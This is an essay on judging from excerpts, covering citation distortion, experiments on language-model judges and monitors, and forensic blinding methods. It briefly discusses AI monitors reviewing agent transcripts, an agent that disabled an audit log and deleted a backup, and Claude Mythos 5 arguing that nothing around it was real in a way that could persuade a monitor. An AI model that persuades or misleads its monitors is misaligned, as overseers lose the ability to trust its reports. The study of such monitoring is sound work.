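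The authors knew the source better than any outside rater could. But they too were judging an excerpt, because they saw only one paragraph of the citing paper, and they may have been touchy about their own work or flattered by the attention. The low response rate is a larger concern. The researchers sent 127,928 invitations, and only about 2% of those invited took part. Wakeling and colleagues mainly blame spam filters, which would not necessarily bias the results, but authors with a grievance may have been more willing to reply.

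About 24% of authors said that the citing paper oversimplified their article, but 44% of them still considered the citation appropriate. One wrote that the statement lost some nuance but was "good enough". That is a sensible standard for a passing reference, and this tolerance suggests that the 16.6% figure reflects more than pedantry.

A mistaken reading can also spread until it becomes the usual one. In a study cited by Wakeling and colleagues, Andreas Stang and others examined references to a commentary on a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. The commentary opposed using the scale in systematic reviews, but 98% of the indirect quotations of it presented it as supporting that use. Stang's team concluded that the vast majority of those citing the commentary had not read it.

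Few authors try to correct such errors. In the survey, 43.0% said they had never come across an inappropriate citation of their work, and 46.4% had seen one but done nothing. Only 11.3%, about one in five of those who had found a problem, had ever taken action, usually by contacting the citing authors. Early-career researchers were even less likely to act. Some authors said they had no time, and Wakeling and colleagues note that authors also have a reason to stay silent, because a misleading citation still adds to their citation count.

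### How a contested claim came to look settled

Error rates don't show which papers authors left out, because they cover only the citations that authors make. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied these omissions by tracing every citation about a single medical claim.

The claim concerns beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers believed that muscle fibres also produce it in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations they gave for their statements about it. He sorted the citations into supportive, neutral and critical ones. He also identified the papers that contained original data on whether beta amyloid or related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle.

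Ten of the papers he compared had such data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and no more than five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that had written the supportive papers. They reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in patients with other diseases.

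Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive papers. Like the reviewer who received three favourable sentences from a vendor, a reader who followed the references would have found almost only evidence for the claim. Each citation could be accurate, but together they proved little because later authors had rarely cited the other six papers.

Greenberg calls this citation bias, and he found other processes that made it worse:

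- **Amplification.** Authors cited review articles and other papers that had no data of their own on the claim. Suppose ten papers cite one review, and the review cites the four supportive studies. Readers can now follow 40 routes from a recent paper to supportive data, although nobody has done a new experiment. In the real network, 95% of all such routes ran through four reviews by a single research group.
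- **Diversion.** Authors cited a paper but changed what it meant. One study found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.
- **Turning a hypothesis into a fact.** One paper proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.

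Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Supportive routes grew 777-fold to 220,553. The route count exaggerates the imbalance, because each new citation of a well-connected review adds many routes at once. Comparing the 636 supportive citations with the 21 critical ones is fairer.

Greenberg tested whether bias was responsible by building a simulated version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers in both networks with the kind of calculation search engines use to identify authoritative pages. None of the six critical papers ranked as an authority in the real network, but five did in the simulated one.

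The same pattern appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 successful proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained biased citation or unsupported statements of fact. The agency chose which proposals to release, and those nine seemed to be the most relevant, so the proportion may not hold for the other 18.

The study covers only one claim in one speciality, and it relies on Greenberg's own judgment of what each paper meant, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. Greenberg found that the literature made the claim look much better supported than the published data justified, but he did not test whether the claim is true.

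This doesn't show that the authors were dishonest. Many may never have heard of the critical papers, since no review mentioned them. Researchers who get negative results also have little to write about afterwards. But ignorance can't explain why the laboratory behind the four supportive papers never cited one of its own critical papers, though it cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times.

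### Who is there to object

The critical papers were in print the whole time, so readers could have found them. Unlike jurors, scientific readers can look up most sources, have no hearsay rule keeping material from them, and can publish a correction years later. But they usually lack someone who has both a reason to look for the missing part and the power to put it in front of other readers.

In a trial, the opposing lawyer wants to find what a partial quotation omits, often has the complete statement, and can demand a correction while the jury is still listening. The judge then rules on that demand. In science, reviewers and editors could check a paper's sources, but few journals require them to check each one. The cited author knows the source best but usually learns of the citation only after publication. In one survey, more than half of authors looked at citations of their work no more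 than a few times a year.

A scientific paper therefore resembles a hearing with one side absent, where Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose unfavourable facts. Baethge and Jergas suggest a milder measure, in which journals ask authors to sign a statement that their quotations are correct. This might make authors reread their sources, but an author could sign it honestly after leaving out all six critical papers. A duty to cite known contrary data would go further. It would have applied to the laboratory that ignored its own results, but not to authors who didn't know about those results.

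Spot checks are another option. If 8% of quotations contain a major error and the errors are spread evenly across papers, an editor who checks ten quotations in a paper has a 57% chance of finding at least one major error. Checking twenty raises the chance to 81%. Researchers have recommended such checks for years, and they would be a modest amount of work for a journal, but the error rate hasn't changed. Spot checks also can't reveal a paper that the author never cited. To find one, someone has to search the literature for contrary evidence, as an opposing lawyer would.

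Language models could greatly reduce the work of both kinds of checking. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors and reviewers consider using AI to check references, but they remain sceptical. Authors who rely on it uncritically may make more errors, and a system that learns from the published literature may repeat its mistakes.

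## How language models judge from excerpts

A language model that checks a citation or an agent's transcript judges from the text in its prompt. Adding the source usually helps a great deal, but models still reach wrong verdicts when the prompt contains the right evidence. Recent experiments point to three separate failures. The evidence may be missing from the prompt, it may be present but not affect the verdict, or the model may add a connection between true statements that none of them establishes.

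Suppose a language model had replaced the engineer in the database case. With only the three flagged sentences, it would lack the administrator's order to delete the backup. If it read the order and still reported sabotage, it would have failed to use the evidence it had. If it concluded that the agent left two items out of the finance team's summary to hide them, it would be guessing at the motive. Showing the model more of the transcript would provide the missing order, but wouldn't necessarily make the model use that evidence or stop guessing at motives.

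### Judging without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared the same judge in two conditions. An informed judge sees an output along with the material it had to follow, such as a source document or a set of instructions, while a blind judge sees the output without that material. The model and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so a difference in verdicts should come from the missing material. The comparison used seven public datasets covering answers based on retrieved passages, news summaries, translations, instruction following, arithmetic, general questions and claims about documents.

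In one example, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The reply sounded careful, and a judge that couldn't see the passages found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The judge flagged the reply once it could read the passages, because the error couldn't be detected from the reply alone.

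The clearest overall comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

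Giving the judge the document raised the score by about 0.2. Changing the judge moved the score without the document by at most 0.022, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. Three models are too few to rule out that a much stronger one would do better without the document, but more general knowledge wouldn't reveal what three particular passages said about building costs.

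Giving the judge the source doesn't always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text. For translations from English into two other languages, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

### Which context helps

A judge may need very little of the source. For each claim in an answer, Kumar and colleagues picked the three source sentences that matched it most closely. Together, the selected sentences made up 11% of the source. In a test on 166 answers, a judge that saw only these sentences found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% for a judge that saw the full source. The judge with only the selected sentences also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, which was enough to miss the target the researchers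 had set in advance. When the judge saw the source without the selected sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

This result is encouraging for anyone who works from excerpts, but it depends on how the researchers picked the sentences. Their program searched the whole source for sentences close to the claim, so it could pick sentences that contradicted the claim as easily as ones that supported it. The vendor in the earlier example, by contrast, picked only favourable sentences. In the database case, a search for the lines closest to "Tuesday's backup is gone now" would probably have found the administrator's order on page 6. It would have been less likely to find a line about whether the administrator had authority to give that order, because such a line might not mention backups.

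Text that only looks relevant can mislead a judge. In a separate test, the researchers gave the judge a document that belonged to a different question. False alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, from 12.4 with no document. The judge also found more of the real errors, 76% instead of 61%, probably because it flagged more of everything. With the right document, it found 92% of errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms. Mixing the right document with up to ten irrelevant ones did much less harm, lowering recall by two to five percentage points.

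A more surprising source of harm was a reference summary, meaning a correct summary of the same news article that a person had written. Evaluators often have such references and might show them to a judge as a convenient substitute for the article. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from machine-written summaries:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
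|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The blind judge flagged nearly everything. Access to the article helped mainly because the judge stopped flagging correct sentences, but adding the reference summary undid most of that improvement. Two good summaries of an article can mention different facts, but the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage.

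A reference answer did help when a question had only one right answer. On 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting facts, and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer often repeats the reference. But the judge with the reference also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% instead of 85%.

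In another test on general questions, removing the question improved a blind judge's balanced accuracy by 0.145, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers think the question led the judge to form its own answer and then reject answers that differed from it. This explanation is uncertain because the prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording.

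### Acting on a blind judge's report

Developers often send a judge's report back to the system that wrote the output and ask for a revision. Kumar and colleagues tried this on three tasks and had a program score the revised work. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision:

| Report sent to the system | Instruction following | General questions | Arithmetic |
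|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an order to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the blind judge's reports led the system to fix 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. When told to revise without a report, the system fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, so the system broke them while changing something else. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

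The blind judge in these tests saw neither the request nor the requirements, so it had less context than most real reviewers have. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the judge the user's request and hid only the detailed requirements, as if these were in a separate policy document. The share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points. On general questions, the blind judge could see the question and lacked only the supporting facts. Its reports did some harm to the answers, but hardly more than a bare instruction to revise did.

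In arithmetic, the bare order did the most damage. The system had no new information to check its solution against, so it often changed a correct one. The informed judge did not help in arithmetic either. However, a second judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the results on all three tasks when informed and lowered them when blind. A judge therefore needs the source to give useful feedback, but having the source does not guarantee that its feedback will be useful.

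The same thing could happen with an agent's transcript. If a judge that had read only the three flagged sentences told the database agent to undo its mistakes, the agent might try to restore a corrupt backup.

### Limits of the blind-judge experiments

All three authors work at the same company, Hosho. Several results also depend on an automatic matcher, a small language model that decided whether an error a judge described in its own words was one that human annotators had marked. Measured this way, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found in one dataset from 65% to 91%. A stricter method, which counted overlap with quoted text, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. That method is probably the worse measure here, because a judge without the source can score well by quoting nearly everything. But nobody checked the matcher's decisions by hand, although a second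 model agreed with most of them on that dataset.

The figures for the 11% excerpt, the wrong document and the news summaries all rely on the matcher. The comparison on 1,100 claims and the revision experiments don't, so they deserve more weight.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments to test them. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory, which treats a judge as a kind of control system, failed. They report every failure, but they stored the predictions privately, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written. The measured difference between blind and informed judges doesn't depend on the theory.

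### When the judge has the evidence but doesn't use it

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether judges acknowledge conflicting evidence when all of it is in the prompt. The test used 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset, for which annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting or cherry-picked. Judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

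One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models judged that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Of four newer models judging individually, Mistral Small 4 chose one side in 21% of the conflicting cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 30% and gpt-oss-120b in 48%. They did this even though the instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label, explained when to use it and gave three examples. When Xu replaced these instructions with a brief definition of each label, the rates rose to 59–64%.

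A judge might choose one side because it failed to detect the conflict, or it might detect the conflict and choose anyway. To tell which, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention a verdict. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

Xu decided in advance to trust a judge's answers only if it met certain conditions, including recognising the conflict in at least 70% of the cases it had itself labelled as conflicting. Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b failed this condition, so Xu drew no conclusion about them. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 passed. In cases where they had chosen one side, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, the two models reported a conflict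 only 8% and 12% of the time.

In most of these cases, the two models gave a one-sided verdict even though they could find and quote evidence for both sides. The new question drew attention to the conflict, so the test doesn't show whether they had noticed it when they gave the verdict.

Requiring judges to list the supporting and opposing evidence before deciding helped only partly. The rate of one-sided verdicts fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 one-sided verdicts but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still chose a side, its list included evidence against that side.

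Voting can also hide a conflict that one judge has reported. The panel of three models chose a side in 19% of the conflicting cases. In about half of these, two judges had outvoted a third that had not chosen a side. A rule that let any one judge declare a conflict reduced this 19% to 10%, but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and people may disagree about when evidence conflicts. Xu had two reviewers label 20 claims, and one found an unresolved conflict in three claims while the other found one in two different claims. Xu did not complete a planned larger review, so some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable. The recognition test is less open to this objection because the models themselves quoted material evidence on both sides.

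Models can also fail to use evidence because of its position in a long prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed the evidence for a claim at different points in unrelated text about llamas. Five open models generally became less accurate as the prompt grew from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and did worse when the evidence was away from the beginning and end. On claims about climate, Llama-3.1-70B was right 83% of the time with no evidence and 84% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was a fifth of the way into the longest prompt, its accuracy fell to 54%.

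These models are well behind current ones, so the effect may now be smaller. But the 83% figure is a useful warning about evaluations in general. A model may give the right verdict from memory, so its accuracy on familiar facts doesn't show that it can use an excerpt. A private transcript is a harder test, because the model can't have learned its contents in training.

### An incomplete record can outweigh the documents

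Evaluators often give a judge a database or a summary to help it check a text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines what happens when that material is incomplete. It uses RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. Newer RFCs sometimes replace older ones, so an answer can quote a document accurately and still be out of date.

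The researchers wrote 48 answers that cited replaced RFCs and gave them to four judges. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. When they also had a correct record of replacements, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the outdated citations, which is no better than a simple lookup in the record, since that would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record. For those 24 cases, the record listed the old document as in force, although a judge could still infer from the two texts that the newer document had replaced it. The researchers also tried three other ways of presenting the same incomplete record. The table gives the number of outdated citations that each judge caught, out of 24:

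| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. Performance also dropped when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded.

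The lack of a listed replacement is some evidence that a document is current, but how much depends on how complete the record is. If half the replacements are missing, the record will list no replacement for half of all replaced documents and for every current one. Finding no entry then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2, so it should only halve the odds that a document is out of date. A judge that estimated those odds at 10 to 1 from reading the two texts should still estimate them at 5 to 1. The judges had no information about how many entries were missing, and trusting an official-looking record is defensible when nobody has questioned it.

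Labelling the record as unverified, or adding a true warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Claude's gain could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. False alarms also returned. An older RFC is still valid when a newer one updates it without replacing it. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 such RFCs when it relied on the record, but eight after the warning, the same number as with no record. It seems to have switched to relying on the texts instead of weighing them together with the record.

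In a further trial, judges could report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, while the other judges rarely or never did. For Gemini, at least, the earlier failure to report disagreements was partly due to the format of the review form. Adding a "cannot tell" option might similarly lead judges to report doubts about excerpts.

The experiment is small and covers only one collection of documents. Its main result held when the researchers removed a different, partly overlapping half of the replacements, which brought the total to 36 distinct cases. Replacement RFCs tend to resemble the ones they replace, and the judges may have relied on that resemblance. The judges might find it harder to recognise an outdated contract or regulation from the texts alone.

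### Prior beliefs can outweigh the instructions

A model's judgment also depends on beliefs from its training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models judged whether user requests were safe. They varied two kinds of context: explanations of unfamiliar terms and the definition of "unsafe".

Explaining a term helped when the model probably didn't know it. For 194 prompts with recent slang or references to recent events, a short explanatory note raised the judges' average score by about 10%. For 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, similar notes gave no consistent benefit, probably because the models already understood most of the terms. Irrelevant notes did little harm, unlike the wrong documents in Kumar's experiment. A stray definition may be easier to ignore than a document the judge is told to compare with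 the answer.

Changing the definition of "unsafe" affected the judges' verdicts much less than it should have. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but only about 5% changed. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they were applying a definition learned in training.

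The judges followed the new rules better when the task didn't mention safety. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same categories but called them class 1 and class 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. Most also correctly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. Misunderstanding the definitions was therefore not the main problem.

Some of this rigidity may be deliberate, since developers have good reason to train a safety model to resist instructions that redefine dangerous content as harmless. But the rigidity creates a problem for a company with unusual rules. If the company lets administrators switch off audit logs during a move, a judge might still treat this as misconduct even after reading the rule. The company could test for this with cases where its rules and common practice lead to different verdicts. Replacing loaded labels such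 as "misconduct" with neutral ones might help, although none of these studies tested that on agents' transcripts.

### Connections that the judge supplies

A judge can read every passage correctly and still draw a conclusion that the passages don't establish. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied this with 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, they composed a feed of short, accurate posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. A model first interpreted the feed without knowing which rumour was at issue, then had to say whether the feed supported the rumour.

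One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him near the beginning of the attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he had died first, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In a feed about a siege in a Sydney café, the number 13 appeared alongside reports of hostages. The model accepted that there were 13 hostages, but the posts hadn't established that everyone in the count was a hostage.

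The researchers tested 14 models, five times on each rumour. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, in at least half of all runs the model gave its first interpretation a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour.

Further review changed little. When the researchers accepted a rumour only if at least three of the five runs had endorsed it, the acceptance rate was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. When they gave a second judge the original feed and all five reports, its acceptance rate was between 57.7% and 69.5%. The five reports weren't independent evidence, because they all came from the same feed. The second judge could have checked the posts, but it also saw five explanations that might have made the missing connection look reasonable.

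Most of the 14 models were small or old by late 2026, and the second judge was also small, so current models may do considerably better. The question is also slightly ambiguous, since "yes" could mean only that the feed made the rumour more probable, which would not be entirely wrong. The dataset's rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so the error was treating a claim as established, which did not always mean accepting a false one.

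A passage may influence a judge because it is good evidence or because it invites a bad guess, so finding the most influential passage doesn't show whether the judge was right to rely on it. Hu and colleagues measured how much each post, shown alone, moved a model towards accepting a rumour. Removing the most influential post reversed the verdict in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But in artificial examples where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded similarly to posts that gave valid support.

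The researchers therefore tried checking for support instead of influence. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice establishes it. Their program looked for at least one post that would establish the claim on its own. If the feed strongly promoted a claim and the program found no such post, it warned the judge, which could also answer "uncertain".

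They tested this check on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, scoring a model as correct when it accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11 to 29 percentage points for four models. In a second version with fictional names and newly written feeds, it rose by 6 to 14 points, to between 68% and 77%. These scores are modest, because a judge that accepted nothing would score 66%. Much of the gain may have come from greater reluctance to accept any claim.

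The check also misses claims that follow only from several posts together, such as a plane's rapid descent, which a reader could work out from two altitude readings. With the real names, the program found a directly supporting post for only 39% of the true claims. A stricter check would have to list and find support for each step between the passages and the conclusion.

A judge's instructions could require it to identify the sentence that establishes its conclusion. In the database case, that sentence would have to show that the agent meant to hide the deletion from the company. None of the three flagged sentences does. The third shows only that the agent left something out of a summary for the finance team.

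## When withholding context improves judgement

In most of the experiments so far, reviewers went wrong because they lacked context. But fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw only single tool outputs were better at recognising that a computer system was real than the original model, which had its whole history. An AI judge of news summaries also became less accurate when it was given an accurate reference summary. Extra context does harm when it has little bearing on the question but still pushes the reviewer towards one answer.

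Suppose a fingerprint examiner is deciding whether a smudged print from a crime scene came from a suspect, and a detective mentions that the suspect has confessed. The confession is good evidence of guilt, but it contains no information about the ridges in the print. If it makes her more willing to see a match, the court will hear about the confession and then about a match that partly depends on it.

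In *Biased and Biasing*, the psychologist Itiel Dror (2025) calls this double counting and gives the example of a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. In an invented case, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 100, the eyewitness identification has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the DNA result, judged on its own, has a ratio of 5. Together they bring the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the analyst lets the identification influence her and reports a ratio of 50, the court multiplies by 10 and then by 50. Without any new evidence, the odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

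### A test for biasing context

Forensic scientists distinguish information that is relevant to an examiner's task from information that isn't, and likelihood ratios make this distinction more precise. To interpret the evidence, a reviewer needs any context that changes how probable that evidence would be under each possible answer. Context that only makes one answer more probable in advance can bias her reading without improving it.

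According to Dror, a fingerprint examiner needs the ridge detail, the surface that held the print and the technique used to lift it. The surface matters because a curved one can distort a print, which makes small differences less informative. The examiner doesn't need the suspect's criminal record, because the ridges would look the same with or without it. Yet more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination include that record.

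In the database case, the administrator's order passes the test easily. An obedient agent would rarely announce that it was switching off an audit log without such an order, but almost certainly would after receiving one, so the order removes most of the sentence's value as evidence of misconduct. A rumour that the same agent had misbehaved at another company would fail the test, because it might justify more suspicion overall but wouldn't change the sentence's value as evidence.

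The test suits someone who assesses one piece of evidence for others to combine with the rest. The engineer also decides what happens to the agent, so she may need its track record. She should see that record after judging the passages, and count it once.

Some context is both relevant and biasing. Dror would normally let the reviewer see it, but might withhold it if it is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing. This is sensible, though whoever controls the information must still judge how relevant and how biasing it is.

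Sometimes biasing context can't be separated from the evidence. A pathologist who examines a dead child to decide whether the death was an accident or a homicide can't avoid seeing the child's race. Death certificates in the United States list homicide more often for Black children than for white children, and Dror argues that experience of this pattern can influence the next ruling. The figures come from earlier pathologists' rulings, so they include any bias in those rulings. Dror suggests having a pathologist read the X-rays or scans without knowing the child's race and say whether the injuries are consistent with a fall. This is only a partial remedy, because the rest of the examination remains exposed to the bias.

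A monitor may need an AI agent's written reasoning to judge what the agent intended, but the reasoning can also persuade the monitor, as it did when Mythos 5 argued that nothing around it was real. The monitor could first judge the agent's actions without the reasoning, much as the pathologist reads the X-rays.

### Fingerprint examiners who changed their minds

The FBI matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American, and several experts confirmed the match. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this well-known mistake to test whether a misleading story could change an expert's judgment.

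Researchers recruited five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the next year. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a definite match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then gave the expert that pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgment. The expert had unlimited time and the usual equipment, and was told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

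One expert again found a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who had heard no story, had independently confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The experiment had no group that re-examined old prints without a story, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. If each of the five experts had a 10% chance of changing their mind, the chance that four or more would is about 1 in 2,000. Even with a 30% chance each, it would be about 3%. The sample is tiny, but ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the result.

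A better objection is that the story, if true, was very strong evidence. Someone told that a pair of prints is a famous false match has good reason to believe the prints don't match. But the researchers had asked what the prints showed, and an expert who answers from the story adds no information beyond it.

A second experiment in 2006 gave examiners the kind of information they meet in ordinary work. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This result is much weaker evidence on its own, because 17% is not far above the 10% rate of ordinary inconsistency.

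Later research covers many other kinds of forensic work. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found that confirmation bias had an influence in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one study of DNA evidence, analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

### How sequential unmasking works

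Dror's experts had tried to ignore the story, so telling people to be objective isn't enough. A laboratory can instead control what examiners know when they make each judgment. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to do this for DNA samples that contain material from several people or have partly broken down.

A case manager, who knows about the investigation, decides what to test and how. A separate analyst interprets the results in this order:

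1. The analyst examines only the sample from the crime scene. She identifies the genetic variants in it, estimates how many people contributed, and assesses how likely it is that the test missed some variants.
2. She records which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim. The analyst works out what the remaining contributors' DNA must look like and updates her record.
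4. She calculates how common matching profiles are in the population.
5. Only then does she see the suspect's profile and compare it with what she has written.

The written record matters because DNA results can be ambiguous. A faint signal may be a real variant or noise. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept the signal if the suspect has that variant and dismiss it if he doesn't. If she records her interpretation before seeing his profile, the record will show any later change made to fit it.

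In 2015, Dror and others extended the method to comparisons such as fingerprints, under the name linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material, but the procedure limits those changes and requires examiners to document them. A total ban on revisions would force examiners to keep mistakes that the comparison had exposed.

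A 2021 version also covers work that involves no comparison, such as examining a crime scene. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. A pathologist would therefore examine the body before reading anyone's account of the death. Dror illustrates the effect of order with an ambiguous symbol between an "A" and a "14". People who read from the left tend to see the symbol as a "B", while people who start from the right often see a "13".

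Excerpts complicate the rule of starting with the evidence, because a selector has already chosen what the reviewer sees. If the engineer had first recorded a verdict on the three flagged sentences, she might have formed the kind of lasting false impression that McGlone found. The three criteria suggest a better order. She could start with the administrator's instructions and the list of commands the agent ran, which are more objective than three sentences chosen for sounding like confessions. She could then judge the flagged sentences with the sentences around them, and learn the monitoring program's conclusion last.

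The same reasoning applies to second opinions. In April 2024, an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew those conclusions.

### Objections to withholding information

When Krane and colleagues published their proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, and that laboratories could adopt the procedure without learning whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was needed, but said that people in many fields interpret ambiguous data to fit their expectations, and that it would be a leap of faith to assume DNA analysts were immune.

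Brent Ostrum then examined the eight studies he counted in their support. Four tested only students, and one reanalysed earlier experiments. Of the three that tested professionals, a study of 180 mental-health experts found no statistically significant bias. The other two were Dror's fingerprint experiments, in which the context mostly moved examiners away from a match and rarely led them to declare one, which is the error that could convict an innocent person.

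The 29 studies in the later review largely address the complaint that evidence of bias was thin. They show that context changes verdicts, but they don't fully address Wells's objection because they don't show that a particular way of withholding context makes verdicts more accurate. The procedure's main support is still the general case for blinding, which scientists in most fields already accept when they rely on subjective judgment.

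A more fundamental objection is that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this as a persistent argument and cites a reply by William Thompson, who co-wrote the 2008 proposal. Thompson modelled what happens when irrelevant information lowers the similarity an examiner requires to declare a match. Small changes in that threshold had large effects, and lowering it could markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

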